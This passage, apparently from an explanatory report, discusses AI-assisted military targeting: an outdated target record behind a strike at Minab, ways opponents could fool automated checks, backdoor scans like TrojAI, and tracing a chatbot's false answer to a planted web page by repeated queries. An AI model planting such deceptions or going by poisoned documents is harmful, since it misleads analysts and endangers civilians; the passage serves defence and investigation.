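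To reproduce the Minab error by tampering with the record, an outsider would have to break into a protected database. An opponent could more easily deceive the checks. If software removed every site with a painted playground from the target list, an army could paint one beside a missile store. Visible signs of a school should therefore stop a strike until someone has investigated, but they should not be treated as proof that the site is a school. An opponent could also park military vehicles beside a school to make it look like a base.

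The Atlantic Council's recommendations include better training in AI, rehearsed backup systems and more varied sources of early warning. Varied sources would help against both errors and attacks if they were independent. A backup system that copied the same target database would have preserved the Minab error. Scans like those developed in TrojAI, which look for planted backdoors, would help against one form of attack but would not have caught an outdated classification.

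The Atlantic Council warns that complex AI systems can make foreign interference hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure. In the ship case, investigators would need a log of the analyst's question, the exact version of the chatbot and every document it read. They could ask the same question many times, with and without each document. If the false answer appeared in 60 of 100 attempts with a certain web page and in only two of 100 without it, the page was probably the main cause. If removing documents made no difference, they would look more closely at the model. The log could lead investigators to a false page, but they would need other evidence to establish whether its author meant to mislead anyone.
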